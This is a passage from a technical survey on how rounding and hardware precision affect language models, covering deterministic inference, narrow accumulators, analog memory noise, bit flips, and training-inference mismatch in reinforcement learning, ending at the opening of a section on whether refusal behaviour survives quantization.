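| Llama-3.2-1B | 133% | 70% | 9% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 354% | 65% | 29% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 347% | 51% | 50% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 374% | 48% | 24% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 345% | 72% | 85% | 49.5% |

MarginGate adds little overhead for the Llama models and the larger Qwen model, has no real advantage for Qwen2.5-7B, and adds more overhead than LLM-42 for the reasoning model. Part of this overhead arises because the prototype has to restart generation from the corrected token, as the serving software doesn't allow changes to single cache entries. The overhead also grows with batch size, rising for Llama-3.1-8B from 29% with batches of 8 to 74% with batches of 64.

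The thresholds are based on measurements, so they do not guarantee identical output on new text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest change in any logit during calibration was 0.91. The worst-case argument above applies here because the measurement covers single logits, and it implies that a threshold of 1.81 should have caught every flip. But with a threshold of 2, 1.7% of answers still differed, and Chu and colleagues had to raise it to 4. The calibration had evidently missed the largest shifts, and a developer measuring $Q$ for a margin penalty could miss them too.

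Margin training can reduce the number of selective checks by widening gaps, but the effect depends on the threshold. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that their penalty reduced the number of checks by 14% to 19% at thresholds below 2. It made no significant difference at a threshold of 4, and it slightly increased the number at 8 because it had also shrunk some of the wide gaps. Four of the five models in the table need thresholds between 4 and 16, so the penalty would probably not reduce the number of checks MarginGate makes for them, unless larger models respond differently.

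### Is identical output the right goal?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against making determinism the default. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and in their view a single fixed answer per prompt hides most of what matters about the model. They report that evaluations using one deterministic answer per prompt underestimate both what models can do and how easily they fail when someone rephrases the prompt. Rare dangerous answers may show up only in repeated samples. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and vote on the answer also lose accuracy when every sample is the same.

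Joshi and colleagues distinguish three goals. *Bitwise determinism* means exactly the same output under any server load. *Distributional reproducibility* means the frequencies of different answers stay the same across seeds, hardware and batch sizes. *Semantic stability* means an answer's meaning, safety and compliance with constraints stay the same even when its wording changes. They would prioritize the second and third goals, but accept that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits.

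Most of their evidence counts against greedy decoding, not deterministic arithmetic. A server with batch-invariant kernels can still sample at random. Different random seeds would give varied answers, and reusing a seed would reproduce its answer exactly, so an auditor could sample thousands of answers and then reproduce a dangerous one. Their argument about computing time is stronger. Many users would not accept 60% more of it to make a model always answer that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and never "New York City", when both are true. For benchmarks, Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars where computing power allows, and FP32 for a single greedy run.

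The objection applies more directly to margin training, which changes the model's output probabilities. A target margin of 1.5 pushes the model to make its top token at least 4.5 times as probable as the second at every step, even when two continuations are equally good. Deterministic kernels leave the probabilities almost unchanged.

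## Can training compensate for chips that compute inexactly by design?

Some chip designers deliberately accept errors larger than the rounding differences between GPUs, to save energy or circuit area. Training can compensate for much of the effect of these errors if developers know in advance what they look like. It can rule out overflow in narrow registers, and in simulations it has recovered about half of the accuracy that small language models lose to analog noise. Recent work comes close to this without retraining.

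### Overflow in narrow accumulators

An *accumulator* is the register that holds the running total while a chip adds up the products in a matrix multiplication. Integer chips usually give it 32 bits, even when the weights and activations have only 8. *A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) notes that 16-bit accumulators can make some processors up to twice as fast. But a signed 16-bit register can only hold totals from −32,768 to 32,767. With unsigned 8-bit inputs and signed 8-bit weights, a single product can be as large as 255 × 127 = 32,385. Two of these add up to 64,770, which *overflows* the register, and with the usual wraparound arithmetic the stored total becomes −766. A chip can instead clip the total at the limit, but that takes extra circuitry and makes the result depend on the order of addition.

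A2Q prevents overflow by limiting the weights during training. Let $x_i$ be the integer inputs, with $N$ unsigned bits, $w_i$ the integer weights, and $P$ the width of the accumulator. Then

$$\Big|\sum_i x_i w_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |x_i|\,|w_i| \;\le\; 2^N \sum_i |w_i|$$

so the total always fits if

$$\sum_i |w_i| \;\le\; \frac{2^{P-1}-1}{2^N}$$

For a 16-bit accumulator and 8-bit inputs, the limit is 32,767/256, or just under 128. The bound holds for every possible input and every partial sum.

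This limit forces most weights in a long sum to be zero. The weights are integers, so each nonzero one adds at least 1 to the absolute sum, and at most 127 of them can be nonzero. In a sum of 4,096 products, a common length in language models, about 97% of the weights would have to be zero. The limit roughly doubles if the weights also add up to zero, because the positive and negative weights then each make up half of the absolute sum. Splitting a long sum into blocks, each with its own accumulator, applies the limit to each block separately, but the chip then needs a wider register to combine the subtotals.

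To enforce the limit, A2Q stores the weights of each output channel as a direction and a size, where the size is the sum of their absolute values. Training can change both, but the software caps the size. The quantizer rounds every weight towards zero, so rounding can't push the sum over the cap. Colbert and colleagues tested this on four small networks for classifying or enlarging images. Most of the networks lost less than 1% of their performance with a 16-bit accumulator. On average, up to 92% of the weights became zero while the networks kept 99.2% of their floating-point performance. However, rounding towards zero worked badly without training.

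Since 2025, work on accumulators for language models has mostly moved away from training. AXE, a 2025 method from a group that includes Colbert, applies accumulator limits during post-training quantization. *SIRA* (2025) takes a finished model, calculates the range each sum can reach, and picks the smallest accumulator that is safe for those weights.

Wong, Rakela and colleagues (2026), in *MIAO*, designed narrower floating-point accumulators for chips that use MX formats. In their baseline design, BF16 accumulation takes up about 65% of the multiplier array's area. The array passes each running total down through rows of multipliers, each of which adds one product. Totals are usually smaller in the early rows, so MIAO uses narrower accumulators there and wider ones in later rows. It also lowers the MX block scaling where this doesn't hurt accuracy, which keeps the totals smaller. A search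 over possible widths reduced the array's area by up to 38.7% and its energy use by up to 36.1%. Perplexity rose by at most 1.6% across six language models, on top of the rise from MX quantization.

MIAO checks its designs by measuring perplexity on sample text, so it gives no guarantee for other inputs. *A2Q+* (2024), a follow-up to A2Q, warns that estimating overflow from sample data requires knowing what inputs the model will receive, and that relying on the estimates can create security vulnerabilities. A2Q's guarantee is most useful where someone might choose inputs to cause a failure.

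### Noise in analog memory chips

Analog in-memory chips avoid moving weights between memory and processor. They store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory device and apply the inputs as voltages. Each device passes a current proportional to its weight times its input, and the currents along a column add up to the dot product. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100 GPU for models that fit on the chip. Attention and other operations without fixed weights still run on digital circuits.

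Errors enter at several points. The chip sets a conductance by repeatedly writing and reading the device until it is close to the target, and the remaining error is called *programming noise*. Conductances also fluctuate from one reading to the next, and in phase-change memory they gradually fall, or *drift*. Devices drift by different amounts, so multiplying the output by a single factor cannot fully correct it. Converters that turn digital inputs into analog signals and the resulting currents back into numbers also add error. They have few bits and usually a fixed range, so they clip large values and round small ones, as a quantizer with a fixed step size does.

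Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained two language models to tolerate these errors: Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. In each forward pass, they replaced every weight $w$ with

$$\tilde w = w + \gamma\, w_{\max}\, \tau$$

Here $w_{\max}$ is the largest absolute weight in the channel, $\tau$ is a random draw from a bell curve with variance 1, and $\gamma$ is between 0.02 and 0.03. Training with this noise, which is scaled to the weights, penalises curvature. They also simulated 8-bit converters, using the straight-through estimator for the gradients.

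Outliers cause the same problem here as in quantization. If the largest weight in a channel is 0.90 and $\gamma$ is 0.02, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.018. An outlier of 3.5 would raise this to 0.07, as large as some of the ordinary weights. Büchel and colleagues therefore clipped the weights to a fixed multiple of each channel's standard deviation after every update. Clipping improved robustness more than training with noise did, and using both worked best.

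The training used distillation, as in LLM-QAT. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text and then served as the teacher. Training Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 older V100 GPUs.

The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks. The noise columns show accuracy under simulated programming noise, based on measurements from a 64-core phase-change chip. LLM-QAT and SpinQuant have 4-bit weights, and this version of SpinQuant recomputes its activation ranges for every token.

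| Version | Phi-3-mini, no noise | Phi-3-mini, noise | Llama-3.2-1B, no noise | Llama-3.2-1B, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0 | 62.0 | 45.5 | 35.7 |
| Analog foundation model | 68.4 | 66.2 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| LLM-QAT | 65.7 | 60.6 | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| SpinQuant | 67.6 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 33.0 |

Noise lowered the original Phi-3-mini's score by 8.0 points. With noise, the analog version scored 3.8 points below the noise-free original, even though its figures also include converter errors. The effect was larger on GSM8K, where noise reduced the original's score from 79.9% to 58.5% and the analog version's from 76.2% to 71.4%. Noise also reduced the share of harmful requests that the original refused from 82% to 73%, while the analog version's share stayed at about 81%.

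The gains carried over to ordinary digital hardware. When Büchel and colleagues simply rounded the analog models' weights to 4 bits, Phi-3-mini scored 66.6 and Llama 41.9. These scores were one to two points better than those of the LLM-QAT models, which had been trained for 4-bit weights, and within a point of SpinQuant's. Training for 4-bit rounding gave less protection against analog noise. Büchel and colleagues think that QAT models overfit to the fixed errors of one quantizer. Training with random noise of about the right size seems to prepare models for a wider range of errors, as the second-order estimate would suggest.

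### Analog accuracy without full retraining

Karfakis and Gupta change how the chip represents each layer and leave the trained function as it was. They subtract the average input from each channel and add its known contribution back digitally, so that this fixed part never passes through the noisy circuits. They then rotate the inputs and outputs to spread out large values. On the same models and with the same noise level as Büchel and colleagues, they measured these average scores:

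| Model | Unmodified | Analog foundation model | Centring and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

These averages cover four tests of knowledge and common sense. They leave out GSM8K, where noise damaged the original models most, so they may understate the value of training. Larger models recovered better. With 6-bit output converters and resistive memory, training raised the score of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 from 27.0% to 72.2%, close to its floating-point score of 74.4%.

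The rotations have to account for how the hardware divides a weight matrix. A large matrix covers several memory arrays, and each array converts its own partial sum to digital form. An ordinary rotation spreads an outlier across all the arrays, so every converter needs a wider range. Karfakis and Gupta therefore keep each input rotation within one array. When they applied QuaRot, a rotation method for digital chips, directly to the arrays, it scored up to 44 points lower than their method.

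Another option is to leave the analog weights fixed and train only a small add-on. In *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters*, Li, Ferro and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product corrects a layer's output. With simulated hardware noise, this raised the reasoning accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 38.0% to 70.7%. The gap to the digital version shrank from nearly 30 points to about 15.

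### Flipped bits in memory

Lowering the voltage of ordinary digital memory saves energy but flips some stored bits. The damage depends on which bit flips. In an 8-bit weight, flipping the lowest bit changes the code by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128, about half the range. If 1% of bits flip, about 8% of 8-bit weights and 4% of 4-bit weights contain at least one error.

The usual remedy is to flip bits at random during training. The software flips each bit of the quantized weights with a chosen probability, computes the loss with the corrupted weights, and updates the clean ones. Yayla and Kumar (2026) argue against this method in *MCEL* because it needs a random decision for every bit and because earlier studies found that high error rates during training reduce accuracy. In one case, simulating a special circuit made the process about ten times slower.

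MCEL instead trains an image classifier to prefer the correct class by a wide margin, so that errors in the weights are less likely to change the answer. It first limits each logit $y_k$ to the range from $-L$ to $L$ with a smooth curve, $\tilde y_k = L \tanh(y_k/L)$. It then subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct class $i$ before computing the usual label loss:

$$-\log \frac{e^{\tilde y_i - m}}{e^{\tilde y_i - m} + \sum_{j\neq i} e^{\tilde y_j}}$$

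Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5. The ordinary loss is only 0.007, so training does little to widen the lead. With a margin of 32, the loss is about 27 and stays high until the lead approaches 32. Without the limit on the logits, a network could satisfy any margin by scaling up all its logits, which would also scale up the effect of the errors. MCEL widens the lead of the correct answer, whereas the logit-gap penalty for GPU rounding widens the lead of whichever answer currently ranks first.

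Yayla and Kumar trained networks with weights of 1 to 8 bits on four image datasets. In their best reported example, a 4-bit network for recognising clothing was 15.3 percentage points more accurate when trained with MCEL than with the ordinary loss, with 1% of the weight bits flipped. The benefit was smaller at 8 bits, and MCEL helped little with the 8-bit network on Imagenette, the hardest of the four datasets.

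Yayla and Kumar never directly compared MCEL with training with bit flips, so these results do not show that MCEL works better. Their main baseline was the ordinary loss without flips, and they relied on earlier studies for their case against flips. For one-bit networks they also tested an older margin loss, which did slightly better than MCEL on one dataset and worse on another. MCEL has the practical advantage of needing no model of the hardware's errors. But Yayla and Kumar say it does not directly extend to models that generate sequences, so its value for language models is unknown.

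### Errors that vary from chip to chip

Manufacturing differences can change which errors a model has to tolerate. Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, simulated a 2-nanometre chip with 24-bit accumulators running at 0.5 volts instead of 0.7. At low voltage, a carry sometimes doesn't reach the highest bits of a sum before the clock cycle ends. When all transistors matched their specification, nearly all the errors fell in the top seven bits, which left 17 reliable bits. With realistic worst-case variation between transistors, errors began as low as the 12th bit, which left 11 reliable bits.

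Having fewer reliable accumulator bits greatly restricts the weights a model can use. By A2Q's bound, with unsigned 8-bit inputs and 17 reliable bits, the absolute values of the weights in a sum can total at most 255. With 11 reliable bits, the limit is 3. Maras and colleagues therefore combined accumulator-aware training with pruning and lower-precision numbers, and slowed the clock for sensitive layers to make more of the accumulator's bits reliable. The simulated chip used 39% less energy than at its normal voltage, and accuracy fell by no more than 1%.

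Analog noise also varies between chips, and even between two attempts to program the same chip. Büchel and colleagues repeated each noisy test with ten random draws of the noise. The original Phi-3-mini's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so its accuracy could differ noticeably from one chip to the next. The analog version's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 points.

Büchel and colleagues trained with generic noise because they thought modeling each chip's exact errors would take too many resources. To test whether this works beyond one device, they doubled the phase-change noise, and the analog Phi-3-mini scored 20.6 points higher than the LLM-QAT version. With noise measured on resistive memory, it led by 7.1 points. Calibrating each chip after manufacture can also correct constant errors in an output's scale or offset, so training only has to deal with the random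 ones. A developer could also adapt the model on the analog hardware itself. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) proposes training adapters this way, although noise then also affects the gradients and weight updates.

A simulation can leave out errors that matter on a real device. Büchel and colleagues included only programming noise and converter limits in their main tests, and tested drift and read noise separately on two benchmarks. They reported in 2025 that researchers had confirmed the benefits of hardware-aware training on recent physical analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million parameters.

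## Why does reinforcement learning fail when generation and training round differently?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so rounding differences during generation can change the weights it learns. In bad cases, accuracy rises for a while and then collapses. Making the generation and training software agree more closely can prevent this, even when the model generates answers in 4-bit arithmetic.

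### Two copies of one model

A typical training step has four parts:

1. Fast inference software, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates several answers to each question.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if a mathematical result is correct and 0 if not. The answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average for that question.
3. Separate training software recomputes the probability of every token in these answers, because it needs those calculations to find the gradient.
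4. The optimizer makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then sends the new weights to the inference software.

Generation takes roughly 70% of the training time, according to *QaRL* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so developers use specialised software for it. That software computes one token at a time, while the training software processes the whole answer at once with different kernels. The two programs therefore compute slightly different probabilities even when they use identical weights.

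This is the *training-inference mismatch*. If the generating copy gives token $y_t$ the probability $\mu(y_t)$ and the training copy gives it $\pi(y_t)$, the mismatch at that token is

$$\delta_t = \log \mu(y_t) - \log \pi(y_t)$$

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured an average log-probability difference of 0.00065 per token between the generating and training copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with both copies in BF16. Its answers averaged about 5,600 tokens, so the differences added up to 3.65 per answer. Since $e^{3.65}$ is about 38, the training copy assigned a typical answer a probability about 38 times lower than the generating copy did.

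Training is *on-policy* when the answers come from the same probability distribution that the optimizer is improving. The average update should then be

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where $A(y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$. But the answers actually come from $\mu$, so some kinds of answer appear too often and others too rarely, which biases the gradient. The training has become *off-policy*.

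Standard algorithms such as GRPO limit how far one update can move a token's probability, but this safeguard doesn't detect the mismatch between generation and training. As Ke and colleagues point out, it compares the new probability with the old one, and the training software computes both. Their ratio therefore starts at exactly 1, however large the mismatch is.

### Replacing BF16 with FP16

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch between generation and training to the low precision of BF16. FP16's rounding errors are about one eighth as large, and using it for both generation and training made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

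A test of the effect on learning used 1,460 mathematics problems that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time. A reliable training method should approach 100% on these problems. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. In FP16, training was stable and reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm made almost no difference.

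Before reinforcement learning, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and FP32, so the extra precision did not by itself make it better at mathematics. Training in BF16 also became stable when only the generating copy used FP32, but this made generation nearly three times slower.

Qi and colleagues found similar benefits in a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a model from the Llama family. The mismatch grew before runs collapsed, so developers could use it as a warning. Some tokens eventually had a probability near 1 in one copy of the model and near 0 in the other. The researchers suspect, but have not confirmed, that the optimization itself favours such tokens.

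FP16's weakness is its narrow range. It loses precision below about 0.00006 and cannot represent anything above 65,504. A gradient of 0.00000001 would round to zero. The usual remedy is *loss scaling*. The software multiplies the loss by a large number, such as 65,536, which turns this gradient into 0.00066, and then divides the gradient by the same number before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the software switches to a smaller multiplier. All the GPUs have to use the same multiplier, which complicates large training runs.

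Qi and colleagues argue that range matters less after pretraining, because the sizes of the weights and activations have settled by then, though they accept that very large models might still overflow. Gu and colleagues got invalid gradients at a much smaller scale when their 4-bit training system used FP16 latent weights with loss scaling, but not when it used BF16 ones.

### Rounding in the same places

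Ke and colleagues stabilised training without leaving BF16. They started from the fact that compiled and uncompiled code can round differently. A compiler can merge several operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate numbers in FP32 and rounds only the result, while separate kernels round to BF16 after each operation. In four test runs, training was stable when the generating and training copies were both compiled or both uncompiled, and collapsed when only one was compiled. Removing compilation from the generating copy therefore stabilised a run, even though it added rounding.

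Compilation changed the rounding in three parts of the models: the position encoding, the activation function in the feed-forward layers, and the addition and normalization between layers. The position encoding, RoPE, tells attention where each token is by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on the token's position. One rotated number is

$$x_1\cos\theta - x_2\sin\theta$$

Suppose the two products are 1.003 and 0.996, which differ by 0.007. If the software first rounds each product to BF16, they become 1 and 0.9961, which differ by only 0.0039. Because the products are nearly equal, a rounding error that is small relative to each of them is large relative to their difference.

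Ke and colleagues kept these intermediate numbers in FP32 in the training copy, to match what the compiled generating copy already did. They tested four Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary BF16 run collapsed for every model. Changing only the RoPE path prevented collapse in every run. In the three models they timed, a forward and backward pass took 0.90% to 2.04% longer with this change. Changing all three parts also prevented collapse, but the pass took 5.33% to 10.92% longer.

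Most of the disagreement remained, as the table shows for the three models whose mismatch they measured at fixed weights.

| Model | Average mismatch per token | Reduction, RoPE path in FP32 | Reduction, all three parts in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00074 | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.00038 | 8.9% | 12.5% |

Surprisingly, a 3.4% reduction was enough to prevent a collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the updates much more than others, but they have not shown how. The average mismatch at the start of training is evidently a poor predictor of whether a run will collapse. These results also weaken the claim that BF16's precision is the root cause, since BF16 was precise enough once the two copies rounded in the same places. In two of the models, adding precision only to the activation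 function increased the mismatch.

Ke and colleagues also ran both copies with the same software and batch-invariant kernels, which reduced the mismatch to zero. Training was stable in this setup too, so exact agreement is sufficient for stability but apparently not necessary. Their tests all used mathematics problems and Qwen-type architectures, and developers of other models would have to find the sensitive places themselves.

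### Correcting the objective

Developers can also leave the arithmetic alone and correct the gradient with *importance weights*. The software multiplies each token's contribution by

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}$$

so tokens that the generating copy produces too often count less. A few weights can be very large, so most methods limit them. *Truncation* replaces any weight above a cap $C$ with $C$, and *masking* replaces it with zero. If the generating copy gave a token a probability of 1% and the training copy gave it 4%, the weight is 4. With a cap of 2, truncation reduces it to 2, while masking ignores the token.

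Weighting each token separately leaves some bias because it doesn't account for how likely the preceding text was. In the BF16 test by Qi and colleagues, truncated token weights raised peak accuracy to 82% in one framework and 88% in the other, but only delayed the collapse.

Weighting the whole answer by the product of its token weights removes this bias, but that product varies enormously. For small differences, the average mismatch is about half the variance of $\delta_t$. If tokens are independent, the figures from Ke and colleagues then imply that the logarithm of an answer's weight has a mean of −3.65 and a standard deviation of 2.7. Half the answers would have a weight below 0.03, and one in a hundred would have a weight of about 14 or more. A mask with a cap of 3 would discard only 4% of the answers, but those answers would account for about 80% of the total weight.

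Masking whole answers was the only correction that Qi and colleagues found to be stable in BF16, but it learned slowly, as expected with so few effective examples. It peaked at 95%, compared with 99% in FP16, and reached 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 39%. They attribute part of this difference to a *deployment gap*, in which the correction finds good weights for the training copy, but users get the generating copy. Slow learning could also explain some of it. The correction also adds about 25% to the compute needed for training in common GRPO software, because it requires an extra forward pass.

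### Replaying the choice of experts

Rounding causes an additional problem in mixture-of-experts models, where a small *router* network scores the experts for each token and only the highest-scoring ones run. If two experts have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can make the training copy use a different expert from the generating copy, and the outputs may then differ a lot.

*Routing replay*, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025 as R3, records which experts the generating copy used and makes the training copy use the same ones. This prevents the two copies from using different experts, but rounding differences inside the experts remain. It also does not correct the bias in the gradient, so developers often combine it with importance weights.

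Keeping the router in higher precision also helps. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *FP8-RL* that an FP8 router produced a larger mismatch than a BF16 one, and that FP32 improved little on BF16.

### Generating answers in 8 bits

Generation takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, so developers have a reason to quantize it, but doing so increases the mismatch with training. FP8-RL keeps the training copy of the model in BF16. After every update, it rounds the new weights to FP8 and loads them into the generating copy. It then corrects the gradient using truncated per-token importance weights.

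For Qwen3-8B-Base, this kept accuracy on AIME 2024 close to that of an ordinary BF16 run. Accuracy was noticeably lower without the correction. Storing the KV cache in FP8 as well made generation up to 44% faster. The software had to recalculate the cache's scales after every update, because the keys and values change with the weights.

The same approach failed in a longer test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. With BF16 training and FP8 generation, the mismatch grew, then spiked around step 700, and accuracy fell sharply. Truncated weights did not prevent this. A run that used FP8 for both training and generation stayed close to the BF16 run. Qiu and colleagues did not use routing replay, which might have prevented the failure.

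Gradients vary more in size than weights, so training in FP8 needs some care with them. When the backward pass used E4M3, an FP8 format with a maximum of 448, gradients in the expert layers overflowed and training collapsed after about 500 steps. Training was stable with E5M2, which has one more exponent bit, one fewer fraction bit and a maximum of 57,344.

### Simulating 4-bit weights during training

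At 4 bits, developers can align the two copies with QAT. Without it, the training copy might use a weight of 0.31 while the generating copy uses the rounded value, 0.4. With QAT, both use 0.4. The rounding error remains, but it is the same in both copies, so it no longer contributes to the mismatch.

In QaRL, the training copy does the forward pass with real low-bit matrix multiplications instead of simulated ones, then sends the same low-bit weights to the generating copy. The table shows average scores on mathematics benchmarks with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

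| Model | BF16 throughout | 4-bit generation, BF16 training | QaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 34.5 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 52.1 | 45.7 | 51.2 |

QaRL recovers most of the loss, but part of the improvement comes from a new training objective. Gu and colleagues noticed that the repetitive or garbled tokens in quantized models' long answers have low probabilities, so small changes in probability produce large ratios. A rise from 0.02 to 0.05 is a factor of 2.5, whereas one from 0.77 to 0.80 is a factor of only 1.04. GRPO's usual limit on this ratio doesn't restrict such rises in answers with a negative advantage. The new objective limits the ratio in both directions and applies the limit to whole answers, so one garbled or repetitive passage can exclude an answer from the update.

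The results for Qwen3-8B-Base roughly separate the two effects. Across three benchmarks, the average score was 57.2 with BF16 training and 49.2 with unaligned 4-bit generation. The new objective alone raised the latter to 52.1, and adding the aligned forward pass raised it to 54.2. For the 30-billion-parameter model, each training step was 1.3 times as fast with QaRL as with BF16, and 1.4 times as fast with unaligned 4-bit generation.

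### Why 4-bit activations are harder

Sharing a quantizer works for weights because both copies start from the same numbers. Activations already differ slightly before rounding, and rounding can magnify the difference. *TRACE* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an activation is 60.24 in one copy and 59.76 in the other. Divided by their shared scale of 24, these become 2.51 and 2.49, which the FP4 grid rounds to 3 and 2. Multiplying by the scale again gives 72 and 48, so the difference has grown from 0.48 to 24.

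In *QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a mixture-of-experts model collapsed after about 150 steps when the generating copy used NVFP4 weights and activations and training used BF16. Simulating the weight rounding during training reduced the mismatch, but simulating the activation rounding did not. *QUADS* therefore simulates only the weight rounding. It reduces the activation error in the generating copy by quantizing the error that remains in the worst channels after the first quantization. This gave an average score of 72.9, compared with 73.2 for BF16 and 51.4 for the unaligned run.

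TRACE instead makes the training copy follow the generating copy's rounding. The generating copy records how it rounded each activation and each entry in the KV cache, and the training copy then rounds to whichever of the two neighbouring grid values is closer to the recorded one. In the example, the training copy would round 2.51 down to 2 if the generating copy had rounded its own value to 2.

Recording everything could take up to 51 terabytes per training step for long answers. Wang and colleagues found that over 99% of disagreements were between neighbouring grid values, so it is usually enough to record one bit per value and the scales. They record these only for the second half of the layers, and a training step takes 7.4% longer than with unaligned FP4 generation.

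The comparison of the methods used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the experts' weights and activations and the KV cache in NVFP4. The scores are averages over LiveCodeBench and three sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| BF16 generation | 74.9 |
| Standard QAT | 59.6 |
| QaRL | 58.6 |
| QUADS | 68.8 |
| TRACE | 75.3 |

All of these runs used routing replay and limited the importance weights, but these measures were not enough to protect standard QAT. The 4-bit cache made the task much harder. With a BF16 cache, standard QAT scored 71.1. QaRL's poor result here is consistent with its earlier success, because its main experiments left activations in 16 bits.

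### Does quantization noise help exploration?

In reinforcement learning, a model can improve only if it sometimes tries answers better than its usual ones. *QeRL* (2025) argues that rounding errors encourage this by raising the model's *entropy*, which means spreading probability over more tokens. It trains small BF16 adapters while keeping the model's NVFP4 weights fixed. Generation and training both use these quantized weights, so weight rounding creates no mismatch between them.

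QeRL's own results on GSM8K suggest that other 4-bit formats don't help, as they should if rounding noise helped in itself. The last row adds random noise that shrinks during training.

| Weights, with trained adapters | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 76.1 | 88.1 |
| NF4 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| MXFP4 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| NVFP4 | 83.3 | 88.5 |
| NVFP4 with added noise | 83.7 | 90.8 |

Only NVFP4 beat BF16, and by a wide margin only for the smaller model. On harder mathematics problems, NVFP4 without added noise raised the average score by 1.3 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.3 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding noise lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 0.6 points but raised the two larger models' scores by 1.5 and 4.2, respectively. Deliberate noise may therefore help larger models, but this is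 weak evidence that quantization noise does.

Other studies did not find the rise in entropy. Gu and colleagues saw no increase over BF16 except late in unaligned training, when repetitive, broken answers caused it. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), entropy fell during standard NVFP4 training much as it did in BF16. The results may differ partly because QaRL updates all the weights, which gives the model more opportunity to adapt to the rounding than QeRL's adapters do.

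Any exploration benefit would probably fade during training. *EfficientRollout* (2026) used a 4-bit copy of a model to propose tokens for the full-precision model to accept or reject. As reinforcement learning made three full-precision models more confident, they accepted the 4-bit copy's first proposal more often. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that NF4 weights with adapters matched BF16 on five benchmarks at 32 billion parameters. This result supports using 4-bit weights to save memory but doesn't show that they improve learning.

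### Does the trained model work better in 4 bits?

A stable training run doesn't prove that low-bit reinforcement learning produces a better low-bit model than training in BF16 and quantizing afterwards. Gu and colleagues' main results don't include this comparison, but Wang and colleagues made it for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Quantizing the BF16-trained model to NVFP4 with three PTQ methods gave average scores of 70.4, 71.0 and 71.4, while the model trained with TRACE scored 75.3 in NVFP4.

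TRACE beat the best PTQ method by 3.9 points, though most of that gap comes from one set of competition problems, HMMT 2025, where TRACE scored 70.0 and that method scored 60.1. On the other three benchmarks, TRACE beat the best PTQ score by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The model also seemed to adapt to its format during training, since on HMMT it started below the BF16 run and caught up after about 120 steps.

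Some developers already train this way. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a model whose expert weights go through simulated MXFP4 rounding from supervised fine-tuning onwards. During reinforcement learning, the model generates its answers with real MXFP4 weights.

However, Wang and colleagues compared TRACE only with PTQ. Distillation after reinforcement learning is a stronger alternative to PTQ, and it recovered most of AceReason's lost accuracy. A developer who mainly wants a good 4-bit model may therefore do as well by training in BF16 and distilling afterwards, though TRACE also makes generation up to 5.4 times as fast during training.

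## Does safety behaviour survive quantization, and can training protect it?

A model can keep its benchmark scores when quantized to 4 bits and still respond differently to harmful requests. Ordinary quantization has made some models refuse less and others refuse more, and neither bit width nor perplexity predicts which will happen. Several methods restore lost refusals during or after quantization, but researchers have published very little on simulating quantization's rounding while a model is still learning to refuse.

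### Why refusals can change while perplexity stays level

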